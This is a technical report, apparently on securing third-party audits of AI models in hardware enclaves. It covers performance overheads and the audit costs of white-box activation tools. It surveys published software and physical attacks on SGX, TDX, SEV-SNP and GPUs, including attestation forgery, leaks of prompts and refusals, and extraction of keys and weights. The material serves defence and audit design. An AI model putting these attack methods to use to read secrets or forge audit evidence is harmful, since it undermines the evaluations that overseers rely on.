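| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s | vLLM, not adapted | 30–48% |

All four groups work for companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing, though two of them published figures unfavorable to it. Lower figures often come from older hardware. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, reported a loss of less than 7% for typical use, and the "less than 5%" that Trask and colleagues give comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100. Blackwell tends to lose more than Hopper because its GPUs finish their calculations sooner, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the time, and because the distrusted switches can no longer add up results from several GPUs.

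### Looking inside the model costs more

White-box tests are even slower. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1 on eight H200s with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that extracts a model's activations. The results appear in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post by Tinfoil, which sells the platform that Pour Demain used.

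Confidential mode made ordinary serving of GLM-5.1 take 6.7% longer, and serving with the tool attached take 33.4% longer. The post's text gives a range of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, but its table shows that the upper figure belongs to a second model, which it does not name. The timings in seconds belong to that model too:

| Second model | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
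| CUDA graphs off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| CUDA graphs off, tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The tool attaches small pieces of code, called hooks, to the model's layers. Replaying a CUDA graph skips these hooks, so the tool has to turn CUDA graphs off, and the processor goes back to sending every instruction separately. The middle row shows that turning the graphs off alone accounts for most of the increase.

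The percentages don't show how much of the slowdown comes from the tool. Turning CUDA graphs off made the model about 3.5 times slower even without an enclave, so most of the extra time in a white-box test would arise on an ordinary server as well. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning them off only for the layers under study, which nobody had yet done. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which proposes a "glass-box" design, likewise describes the hardware as ready for production, but the software for examining the model still has to be built.

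### A worked estimate for one audit

Suppose an audit of a model like GLM-5.1 would take 100 hours of ordinary testing on eight H200s, plus 20 hours of white-box tests at normal speed. This is a generous allowance, because MiniMax-M2.7 reached roughly 2,500 tokens per second in confidential mode, and at that rate 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would take about 22 hours. GLM-5.1 is larger and would be slower.

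Turning CUDA graphs off increases the 20 hours to 70, if GLM-5.1 slows down as much as the unnamed model did. The enclave then adds 6.7% to the ordinary tests and 33.4% to the white-box tests. VoltageGPU, a GPU rental company, advertises a confidential H200 at $3.60 an hour and says a confidential H100 on Microsoft's Azure costs $14 an hour. Those are marketing figures, so they serve here only as a low and a high price per GPU.

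| | Ordinary server | Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests | 100 hours | 107 hours |
| White-box tests | 70 hours | 93 hours |
| Total | 170 hours | 200 hours |
| Rent at $3.60 per GPU-hour | $4,900 | $5,800 |
| Rent at $14 per GPU-hour | $19,000 | $22,400 |

At the same hourly price, the enclave adds about $900 to $3,400. If the ordinary tests ran at half speed on unadapted software, the bill would rise by another $2,700 to $10,500. An auditor might reasonably pay that to avoid reviewing a modified server program, since every change adds code that both sides have to trust.

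Loading the weights adds little to the cost, although it can be slow. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode. Idle time is a bigger risk. A week spent fixing incompatible code on the rented machine would cost $4,800 even at the lower price, so it is worth practising with dummy versions on cheaper hardware first. Staff time will probably cost more than any of this. Trask and colleagues report that, in their experience, legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind evaluations more than computing does.

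## Checking the hardware against known software attacks

Researchers have broken every kind of processor enclave that an audit might use, often with software alone. For a software attack, the attacker only needs to run programs on the machine, usually with full control of the operating system or the hypervisor, which a host already has. Before the developer and the auditor choose a machine, they need to know which of these attacks still work on it.

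### Foreshadow and the attestation keys

Intel's SGX has the longest record of successful attacks. That record matters even for an audit in a confidential virtual machine. Intel TDX, which provides such machines, still depends on an SGX enclave to certify its attestation keys, so a flaw in SGX can also compromise TDX.

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) exploits the way processors read memory. To save time, a processor starts working with data before it has finished checking whether the program is allowed to read it. If the check fails, the processor throws the results away, but the abandoned work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor core. A program can find those traces by timing its own reads, and work out from them what the forbidden data was.

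SGX at first seemed safe from this, because a forbidden read of enclave memory did not raise the error that earlier attacks relied on. Foreshadow made the read fail at a different check. According to *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018), the processor then passed on whatever the cache held for that address, whether or not the attacking program had permission to read it. The cache holds data decrypted, so encrypting the main memory made no difference. The attack worked without a bug in the enclave's program, and even when that program wasn't running.

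The researchers also read the machine's attestation key from the Intel enclave that uses it. According to the *Foreshadow* website, they used the key to convince a remote party that code was running in a genuine enclave when it was running outside SGX, under their complete control.

This is worse than losing one program's data, because someone with an attestation key can go on collecting secrets from people who have checked everything they were supposed to check. In an audit, the developer would verify the signature, find the expected measurement, and send its weights to an ordinary server.

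A privacy feature of SGX spread the damage further. Each chip signed as a member of a large group, so its signature did not have to reveal which chip made it. An attacker with one stolen key could therefore impersonate any of millions of chips. Intel did not recommend the fully anonymous mode by default, so some services could at least notice that a report came from a different machine.

### Four more breaks of SGX

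*Plundervolt*, by Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, attacked the enclave's calculations instead of its memory. System software on many Intel processors could adjust the voltage. Lowering it briefly while an enclave was working caused errors in some multiplications and encryption steps, and the researchers recovered full encryption keys from the faulty results. SGX's memory checks missed the errors because they arose inside the processor, before the results reached memory. Intel learned of the attack in June 2019. In December, The Hacker News (2019) reported that Intel had released updates locking the voltage to its default. Intel also changed attestation so that a verifier can confirm the lock is on.

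In *SGAxe*, van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues attacked a machine that had every published fix installed. They built on CacheOut, an attack that pushes an enclave's data out of the cache and into a buffer that leaks. This gave them the key that Intel's attestation enclave uses to encrypt its stored files, which contained the attestation key. They told Intel in October 2019 and published their first results in January 2020, but Intel scheduled the fix for 9 June, more than four months after the weakness became public.

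*SoK: SGX.Fail*, a survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, covers both ÆPIC Leak and Downfall. ÆPIC Leak mattered because it worked on newer Intel chips that Foreshadow and CacheOut had not affected. It exposed only fragments of an enclave's memory, but the researchers rebuilt a whole encryption key from them. Downfall read the vector registers, small stores inside the processor that encryption instructions often use.

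| Attack | What leaked | What the attacker had to control | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow (2018) | Enclave memory, registers and attestation keys | Software on the machine, not always with control of the operating system | Updates to microcode and operating systems; running one program at a time on each core |
| Plundervolt (2019) | Encryption keys, through faulty calculations | The operating system | Microcode and BIOS updates that lock the voltage |
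| SGAxe (2020) | Enclave memory, storage keys and attestation keys | The operating system | Microcode update |
| ÆPIC Leak (2022) | Parts of enclave memory and registers, enough to recover attestation keys | The operating system | Microcode update |
| Downfall (2023) | Vector registers | Software on the same processor core | Microcode update, but none for the 2015 Skylake chips |

### How slowly the fixes arrived

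A fix protects a machine only once it is installed. On older SGX platforms, the fix had to be in place before the processor derived its keys at start-up, so it had to come in a BIOS update from the motherboard's manufacturer. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined about 173,000 microcode updates from six manufacturers. Half of a typical manufacturer's products had a fix 52 days after a flaw became public. The figure was 25 days for HP and 125 for Lenovo.

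Those numbers are somewhat optimistic, because the study left out products that never got a fix and could not measure whether owners installed available fixes. For comparison, the survey cites earlier work that found 78.8% of ordinary software flaws had a fix by the day they became public.

Attestation is supposed to cover this gap. Once Intel knows of a flaw, it can have attestation mark unpatched machines as out of date, so that a verifier can refuse them. But this also takes time. ÆPIC Leak became public on 9 August 2022, and two months later vulnerable machines still had Intel's highest rating. Intel had planned to downgrade them by March 2023. After hearing from the researchers, it moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some platforms and January 2023 for popular servers.

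The researchers used the delay to demonstrate an attack on Secret Network, a blockchain that relied on SGX to keep its users' transactions private. They joined the network with a vulnerable server that Intel still rated as trusted, and extracted a master secret that every machine on the network shared. With this secret they could have decrypted every transaction since the private contracts launched in 2020, although they decrypted only their own. The network switched to a new secret, but that could not make the old transactions private again.

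PowerDVD, a program that plays Blu-ray discs, accepted machines that Intel had already marked as out of date, presumably because refusing them would have driven away customers.

Both sides of an audit can wait for an update more easily than in either of these cases, because the audit runs on one machine and has no customers to lose. Newer SGX platforms also let the operating system install fixes that count towards attestation, without waiting for a BIOS update. An audit should still use fresh keys that protect nothing else, to avoid repeating Secret Network's mistake.

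### Attacks on confidential virtual machines

The hypervisor still schedules a confidential virtual machine, manages its memory and delivers its interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current task to handle an event). Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, review how attackers have used these powers against AMD's SEV-SNP.

Heckler and WeSee, both from 2024, sent false interrupts to a virtual machine. Its operating system handled them as if they were real, which corrupted the machine's data or changed what its programs did. WeSee faked the interrupt through which a protected virtual machine requests services from the hypervisor. The remedies are mostly in software supplied for the audit, such as an operating system that rejects unexpected interrupts or a small, more privileged layer inside the virtual machine that filters them.

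CacheWarp exploited a processor instruction that AMD had implemented badly. A hostile host could use it to discard a virtual machine's latest memory changes, so that programs inside it continued from stale data. RMPocalypse (2025) targeted AMD's table of memory ownership. The main processor and the security processor don't fully coordinate while they set up this table, so the hypervisor could write its own entries. That undermines most of SEV-SNP's guarantees, including trustworthy attestation. AMD has responded to such attacks with firmware and microcode updates that carry higher version numbers.

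Intel's TDX has been vulnerable to single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the virtual machine after every instruction and observes what each one did. If a program takes different steps depending on a secret key, the sequence of steps can reveal the key. TDXdown (2024) got past TDX's built-in defence against single-stepping and could also count the instructions the machine had executed. TDXploit (2025) found further ways to single-step a TDX machine. Intel can strengthen the defence with updates, but the more reliable protection is to write cryptographic code that takes the same steps whatever the key is.

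The Heracles attack (2025) lets a host test guesses about the contents of an AMD virtual machine. The host has the hardware encrypt data of its choosing, then compares the result with the encrypted secret. This works because AMD's memory encryption is deterministic. Newer AMD chips can hide the encrypted memory from the host, but Asad and colleagues point out that this only helps if the feature is turned on.

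Researchers are still finding attacks of these kinds. StackWarp (2026) broke SEV-SNP through a flaw in how processor cores share some of their internal state, and AMD has issued an update against it. Fabricked (2026) broke SEV-SNP through the routing of data inside the chip. Another recent attack used start-up tables that attestation does not measure.

### The Milan root seed

The most serious software attack for an audit is probably the one Shen and Qin published in May 2026. It affects Milan, the generation of AMD EPYC server processors that introduced SEV-SNP, and lets a host forge attestations that look fully up to date.

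AMD had designed SEV-SNP to prevent this. Every chip contains a random 256-bit secret, the root seed, in tiny fuses. When the machine starts, permanent code inside the chip reads the seed and hashes it again and again, the number of times depending on the version number of the firmware. Call the root seed s<sub>255</sub> and the hash function H. Then:

s<sub>254</sub> = H(s<sub>255</sub>), s<sub>253</sub> = H(s<sub>254</sub>), and so on down to s<sub>0</sub>.

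Firmware with version number v receives a secret derived from s<sub>v</sub>, and the chip's attestation key is derived from that secret. (The real design repeats this for several layers of firmware.) Newer firmware can compute the secrets of older versions by hashing further, but older firmware can't compute newer secrets because nobody knows how to reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks version 3 can therefore sign reports as version 3 but not as version 4, so a verifier that requires version 4 should be safe.

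Shen and Qin got around this with two attacks in sequence. The first, MilanLaunchy, uses a flaw that AMD had disclosed briefly in 2021. Milan checks the signature on its firmware while the firmware is still encrypted, and never checks the decrypted result. An attacker who can influence the decryption can run their own code on the security processor under a valid AMD signature.

AMD cannot change the permanent code that contains the flaw, and Milan cannot stop a host from reinstalling old firmware. In 2021, AMD responded by ending distribution of encrypted firmware and raising the version number. This works against an attacker who uses only MilanLaunchy, because they gain control of the security processor but can obtain only the secret for the lowest version.

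The other attack, BadFuse, targets the seed itself. The chip stops firmware from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but AMD had not stopped firmware from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to exploit this. In one, they made the chip accept firmware they had signed themselves and labelled version 255, the highest possible, which in this scheme is as useful as having the root seed. In the other, they altered the seed's fuses and deduced the original values from how the resulting keys changed.

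With the root seed, an attacker can calculate the key for every version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. An updated version number therefore shows only that whoever signed the report had the key for that version. It doesn't show that the old flaw is gone, which is its purpose.

The attack requires control of the host's software and the ability to rewrite the firmware stored on the motherboard. The server's remote management system can rewrite it, so nobody has to open the case. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on an EPYC 7413 and released the complete code. Each chip has its own seed, so a host would have to repeat the attack on every machine it wanted to lie about, but for an audit one machine is enough. A previous owner of a second-hand server might also have kept its seed.

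Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026 and BadFuse on 8 April. AMD published a security brief on MilanLaunchy. On BadFuse, it replied on 29 April that its expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses an already disclosed vulnerability. This answer is weak because the old vulnerability still works on Milan chips, and the 2021 remedy made it harmless only on the assumption that the seed was out of reach.

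Most of the remedies Shen and Qin propose, such as write protection for the fuses, would have to go into future chips. AMD's next two generations already check the firmware after decrypting it, so MilanLaunchy does not work on them. The demonstration covered only Milan, so it is not known whether their fuses have the same weakness. An audit should refuse Milan machines whatever version they report. This is easy to enforce because AMD's certificates identify the chip's generation.

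### Attacks aimed at models and questions

Most of this research targeted encryption keys or passwords, but some targeted AI models. HyperTheft (2024) extracted a neural network's weights by watching how a virtual machine's encrypted memory changed while the network ran. CipherSteal (2025) used the same kind of leak to recover the network's inputs. In both cases the network ran on a CPU. On a confidential GPU, the weights are mostly kept in GPU memory, which the host cannot see even in encrypted form, so these attacks should have much less data to exploit. The developer still has to move the weights through the CPU's memory first, which is a reason to prefer CPUs that can hide their encrypted memory from the host.

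TDXRay (2026) is more alarming for an auditor, because it reconstructed, word for word, users' prompts to a language model running in a TDX virtual machine. It did this without breaking any encryption. Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer converts it into numbers by looking up each piece in a table. The host can see which parts of the table the tokenizer reads, though not their contents, and can reconstruct the text from that. A confidential GPU does not prevent this, since tokenizers normally run on the CPU. The auditor could perhaps convert its questions on its own computer and send only the numbers into the enclave. Converting the model's answers back into text would need similar care.

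Two attacks from late 2026 use timing on GPU servers. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a spy program on one GPU and a language model on another. The spy program had no special privileges and only timed its own reads of the server's main memory. Those reads slowed while the model wrote an answer, and the duration of the slowdown tracked the answer's length with a rank correlation of 0.99.

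For models that give short refusals, the spy could also tell refusals from answers, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955. In an audit of dangerous capabilities, the number of refusals may be a large part of the result. However, the attack needs a model that keeps moving data to main memory, and it failed on about a third of fresh runs. A production set-up that moved data in bursts did not leak.

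*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) examines NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. Customers can divide the GPU into partitions that are supposed to be isolated, but the partitions share the counters used to decide when to move data between processor and GPU memory. A spy in one partition could identify the language model running in another with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate the length of a prompt to within about five tokens on average. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink.

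Neither attack was tested in confidential mode. In Song's tests, the tenants were separate processes, containers or user accounts rather than confidential virtual machines. The tenants in PAGE404 shared one NVIDIA driver, whereas in confidential mode the driver runs inside the customer's own virtual machine, which might remove part of the leak. Encryption alone would probably not remove the leak in Song's tests, because the spy never reads the victim's data.

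### Which attacks matter to an audit

| What the attacker needs | Attacks | What the audit can do |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the machine | The two GPU timing channels; Downfall; a variant of Foreshadow that reads other virtual machines | Rent the whole machine |
| A hostile host | Plundervolt, CacheWarp, Heckler, WeSee, TDXdown, TDXploit, Heracles, HyperTheft, TDXRay | Require current firmware, a hardened operating system and hidden ciphertext |
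| Control of an affected machine, which then allows forged attestations | Foreshadow, SGAxe, ÆPIC Leak, RMPocalypse, the Milan attack | Refuse affected chips and outdated versions |

Renting the whole machine keeps out other customers, but not the host. A hostile host can still run its own programs alongside the audit, so it can also use the attacks in the top row.

Forged attestations deserve the most attention, because they defeat the checks that the other precautions rely on. A verifier can't insist on current firmware if the reported version may be false. Knowing in advance which physical machine will run the audit, and accepting reports only from that chip, helps. The anonymous signatures of early SGX did not always allow this, but AMD's attestation keys are unique to each chip.

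### Whether patching is enough

Defenders of enclaves reply that researchers find these flaws, report them privately and give the chip maker time to fix them before publishing. That happened for most of the attacks here. Publication came about six months after the first report for Plundervolt, seven for Foreshadow and eight for SGAxe. There is also little sign that criminals have used these attacks, though this is weaker evidence than it sounds because, according to the *Foreshadow* website, that attack leaves no traces in typical logs.

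Patching protects a short audit better than a service that runs for years. An audit's enclave might exist for only a week, after which the chip destroys the enclave's memory key. Someone who steals the machine's attestation key a year later can impersonate future enclaves, but the stolen key should not help them read data from a finished audit.

During the six or eight months before a patch exists, an attestation from a vulnerable machine looks exactly like one from a safe machine, and anyone else who has found the flaw can exploit it. A patch also can't bring back stolen weights, and sometimes a fix stops working, as AMD's did on Milan after more than four years.

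Patching is probably enough against a dishonest administrator who relies on published attacks, provided that both sides refuse outdated machines. It gives much less protection against a host that has its own hardware researchers or works with an intelligence agency. The audit agreement should name the chip generations and minimum versions that both sides will accept, and should let either side cancel the test if a new flaw is discovered after signing.

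## Checking the hardware against known physical attacks

Between December 2024 and October 2025, researchers published four attacks that defeat server enclaves by tampering with the machine's memory modules or tapping the connection to them. The equipment for each attack cost between about $10 and $1,000. Intel and AMD have fixed only the cheapest of the four, so a machine with every update installed can still be vulnerable to someone able to open its case.

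### How repeated ciphertexts give data away

The weakness is in the way server processors encrypt their main memory. Intel and AMD use a standard cipher, AES, in modes that mix each block's address into the encryption. If k is the key, a the address and p the data, the ciphertext is

c = E(k, a, p).

The same data at two addresses gives two different ciphertexts, which stops an attacker from usefully moving blocks around. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so whenever a program writes the same data to the same address, the same ciphertext goes to the memory module. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

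As a toy example, suppose that an audit program uses one fixed block of memory to note whether the model answered or refused each question. (Real ciphertexts are 16 bytes long; these are shorter.)

| Question | Data written | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refused | 7C1E | 7C1E |
| 2 | refused | 7C1E | 09B4 |
| 3 | answered | D25A | E83F |
| 4 | refused | 7C1E | 51C6 |

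An observer can't decrypt 7C1E, but can see that questions 1, 2 and 4 had the same outcome and question 3 had a different one. If the observer knows from another source that the model refused question 1, they can read the whole column. In the last column, the encryption also uses a counter n that goes up with every write, so that c = E(k, a, n, p), and the pattern disappears.

Inferring data from its ciphertext works best when the data has few possible values. A block of model weights has so many possible values that an observer would learn little from its ciphertext alone. Cryptographic keys are a better target, because programs often process them a few bits at a time.

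### Why servers lost the counter

Intel's first SGX chips, which went into PCs, did use counters. The processor couldn't hold them all, so it stored most of them in main memory under a tree of further counters and kept only the top of the tree on the chip. If an attacker restored an old block together with its old counter, the check one level up would fail.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first released in 2021, explains why the company stopped using the tree on servers. Each new level lets the tree protect eight times as much memory, but the processor then has to fetch more of the tree from memory, which slows programs. Without the tree, only a small delay for encryption remains.

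Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that the change raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Each added level in the old design multiplied the limit by eight, so reaching 1 TB would have taken four more levels. A 512 MB enclave could hold less than a thousandth of GLM-5's 744 GB of weights, so Intel had a real reason to make the trade.

In their comparison of the two designs, Johnson and colleagues at Intel also acknowledge the loss of protection against physical tampering and replay. The data stays secret only if an attacker sees the ciphertext just once, and not while the system is changing the data. An attacker can violate that condition with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets them watch or alter the signals.

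### Two addresses for one piece of memory

In BadRAM, published in 2024, researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham attacked memory without an interposer. They altered the small chip that every memory module uses to report its size when the machine starts, so that the module reported more memory than it had. The extra addresses then led to memory that already had an address, which is called aliasing.

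AMD's hardware table records the owner of each address, so it did not stop an attacker from reaching a protected block through the block's second address. The attacker saw only ciphertext but could save it and restore it later, which the researchers used to break SEV-SNP's attestation. De Meulemeester and Wilke, in *BadRAM*, put the cost at about $10, with one-time access to the memory module. According to *Rogue Memory*, a web page about the attack, some manufacturers leave the chip that reports the module's size unlocked, which would let an administrator carry out the attack with software alone.

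Intel's server SGX and TDX already had defences against aliasing. AMD has since added a start-up check for aliases, and Asad and colleagues note that an attestation now shows whether the machine completed it.

Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and Birmingham, gets past that start-up check. According to their conference abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026), its interposer costs about $50 and creates aliases after the check has passed, while the machine is running. The researchers again bypassed attestation on AMD servers with current updates.

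The attack had more direct consequences for Intel's SGX, which encrypts the memory of all enclaves on a machine with a single key. An alias from the attacker's own enclave into someone else's can therefore expose the data unencrypted. The researchers extracted the key used to authenticate the machine's attestations. The attack worked on servers with DDR4 memory, an older type. KU Leuven names data centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible attackers, and warns that they could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

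### Recording the memory traffic

WireTap and TEE.fail, both led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, use interposers that only record. WireTap appeared on 30 September 2025, the same day as Battering RAM, and also worked on SGX servers with DDR4. SC Media reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. The forum review *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says they used forged SGX reports against four blockchain networks. One was the test network of Secret Network, which had already lost its master secret to a software attack on SGX in 2022.

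TEE.fail followed four weeks later and matters most for an audit because it works on DDR5, the newer memory that servers built for recent AI chips generally use. Earlier work had put the cost of tapping a server's memory at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The three minutes presumably exclude building the equipment. The kernel requirement would not stop a host, who already controls the kernel.

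The researchers stole signing keys by looking for repeated ciphertext, as in the toy example. To sign, a program multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number that it uses only once. It handles the number a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a small precomputed table for each group of bits. The observer records the ciphertext of each table entry, then sees which ones the program fetches. Each match reveals a few bits of the secret number. Anyone who has that number and the finished signature can calculate the signing key, and the researchers needed only one signature to do it.

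On Intel, the attack gave the researchers the key that certifies attestations for both SGX and TDX, from a machine with Intel's highest rating. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they took a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. The program used code that takes the same steps whatever the key is, and the processor supported hiding the virtual machine's ciphertext from the host's software. Both measures defend well against software attacks, but neither helps when someone records the signals on their way to the memory module.

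| Attack | Memory and processors | Equipment | Time or access needed | What the researchers read | What they forged or bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5; mainly AMD EPYC | About $10 | One-time access to a memory module | Ciphertext, which they could restore later | SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4; SGX on third-generation Xeon | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | SGX attestation key | SGX attestation |
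| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4; SGX on third-generation Xeon, and SEV-SNP | About $50 | An interposer in the running machine | SGX memory and the key that vouches for attestations | SEV-SNP attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5; SGX and TDX on Xeon, and SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | About three minutes | Intel's certifying key, and a signing key inside an AMD virtual machine | SGX and TDX attestation, and through it NVIDIA's |

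### How unprotected GPU work passed NVIDIA's attestation

The TEE.fail researchers went on to show that a stolen Intel key also undermines the evidence about the GPU. They did this without stealing anything from NVIDIA:

1. Each Intel server has a provisioning certification key. An Intel enclave on the machine uses it to vouch for the attestation keys that sign SGX and TDX reports, and Intel certifies it.
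2. The researchers extracted this key and used it to vouch for an attestation key of their own, which they had made outside any enclave.
3. With their own key they could sign TDX reports with any content, including the measurement of software that was not running in an enclave.
4. They tested applications built on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running programs in TDX. The forged reports convinced these applications' checks that a genuine confidential virtual machine was present.
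5. For the GPU, they presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own.
6. They then ran a notebook for writing code and a front end for a language model without any enclave protection, and both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

The NVIDIA signature was valid throughout, but it proved only that a real GPU somewhere was in confidential mode. The remote user also needed to know that this GPU was running the workload. Software inside the confidential virtual machine normally establishes this by requesting a report from its own GPU, but a fake virtual machine can supply a report from another GPU. Checking the processor's and GPU's reports in one place does not solve this unless something ties the GPU to a particular processor.

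### What Intel and AMD have done about it

Neither company disputes the findings. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its bulletin on Battering RAM, that it would not release mitigations because the attack falls outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

Intel (2025) responded in the same way to WireTap and Battering RAM and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It kept that position in its announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Intel also told the researchers that no microcode update could change the memory encryption.

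This position is at least consistent, since Intel had published the limits four years earlier. It is also reasonable for a cloud customer who worries about hackers or a rogue remote administrator but trusts the cloud company to keep its servers physically secure. Asad and colleagues describe AMD's design as trusting a company to guard the hardware while distrusting the same company to run the hypervisor. That distinction can fail in an audit, because a host with a stake in the result has the same motive to tamper with the hardware as with the software.

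Newer hardware has helped against aliasing. Fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors have a mode that stores a short check code with the data, and Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. A more elaborate interposer that also replays the check code might still get through, and the security company Fortanix has described a potential attack of this kind to Intel. The check code doesn't stop an attacker who only records data, and the TEE.fail researchers ran their attack on fifth-generation Xeon.

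A full repair would require new chips. De Meulemeester and Wilke see two options. One is stronger encryption, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have abandoned. The other is to build the memory into the processor's package, which limits the amount of memory. The H100's memory is already inside the package, which is why all four attacks go through the CPU's memory instead. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

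Guidance has changed more than hardware has. Intel now advises anyone who relies on an enclave to find out how the machine running it is physically protected. In 2026 it also published a way for a server's owner to vouch for the machine with a signed certificate.

### Radio signals from the GPU

An interposer can't reach memory inside the GPU's package, but a working chip gives off electromagnetic radiation that varies slightly with the numbers it processes. Encrypting memory can't prevent this, because the chip has to calculate with decrypted weights. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could recover weights from these signals, either with a probe at the chip or with an antenna at a distance.

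The close-range test used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer whose chip has no metal cover. The computer ran a two-layer image network, and the researchers recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. They needed between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings on average (the paper gives both figures), while earlier work needed millions. They made the task easier by setting most of the network's inputs to zero, so that each result depended on one unknown weight.

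For the distant test, the researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on an RTX 4090 gaming card. They placed the antenna 25 centimetres from the chip in some tests and 100 centimetres away, behind glass, in others. From a metre away, they still found traces of individual weights. They tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

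That is far from stealing a model, and Horvath and colleagues write that the attack from a distance is not yet practical. They estimate that recovering a 16-bit weight without knowing its neighbours could take up to 2<sup>44</sup> guesses, or about 18 trillion, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. An attacker also cannot set a language model's internal inputs to zero, because the model first converts each word into fixed numbers. Horvath and colleagues did not test a data centre GPU, or several GPUs working side by side, where the signals would probably interfere with each other.

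The attack assumes that the attacker knows the model's inputs. Most thieves would not know them, but an auditor that also hosted the machine would, because it wrote the questions. The length of an answer is much easier to pick up than the weights, because each token the model generated was clearly visible in the signal. Metal shielding would stop the attack from a distance, but not with a probe next to the chip.

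### Reading secrets and forging evidence

An audit can fail in two ways if someone attacks the hardware, and they call for different precautions.

In one case the enclave is real but the host reads data from it, which could happen even if the audit's score is correct. The host needs its equipment in place while the secrets are in the machine. A developer hosting the audit could learn the questions, an auditor hosting it could try to copy the weights, and a cloud company could try to get both. The published memory attacks extracted keys and other small secrets, but not a large model's weights. Keys may be enough, though, because a host that obtains the key protecting the weights in transit can decrypt the copy that passed through its network.

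In the other case the host forges the evidence, as Foreshadow's stolen keys already allowed, and there may be no enclave at all. The other side then loses its secrets, and the score is worthless because a developer could test a tamer model, or invent the answers, and sign whatever result it liked. The attacker can use a key stolen months earlier from another server, without touching the audit machine during the test, as long as the verifier accepts reports from any genuine chip.

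Accepting reports only from one agreed chip prevents an attacker from using a key stolen from a different machine because, as Sakurai points out, the chip maker's certificate ties the attestation key to the machine it came from. This does not help if the attacker has already stolen the agreed machine's key.

If the host reads from memory the private key that the enclave made when it started, it can decrypt what others send to the enclave or sign a false result in the enclave's name. This matters most for AMD machines, because TEE.fail did not extract AMD's attestation keys. Sakurai explains that Intel's can be stolen because they pass through main memory. However, the researchers did take a signing key from an AMD virtual machine, which would be enough to falsify a result signed with that key.

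Programmers can make repeats harder to find by mixing random data into each block that holds something sensitive. This is feasible for the few programs that handle keys, but hardly for a whole operating system. For everything else, an audit on current hardware depends on keeping potential attackers away from the machine.

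## Deciding who hosts the hardware

Whoever hosts an enclave audit can switch the machine off, watch the traffic going in and out, and tamper with the hardware, and could be secretly ordered by law to help a government do the same. The developer and the auditor each have good reason to want the machine in their own building and to object to putting it in the other's.

### Renting an enclave or owning the machine

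According to Trask and colleagues, the party that launches the enclave gains only the ability to turn it off. Whether that is true depends on what else this party controls. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* separates three jobs that are easy to confuse. Someone launches and maintains the confidential virtual machine, someone runs the hypervisor and the rest of the host's software, and someone owns the server and the building. (Flashbots develops blockchain trading systems that run in enclaves.)

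A customer who rents a confidential virtual machine from a cloud only launches it, and the cloud does the rest. In that case Trask and colleagues are largely right, provided that the enclave's software doesn't let an administrator log in. As they point out, an administrator with a remote login could change the code after the enclave has sent its attestation.

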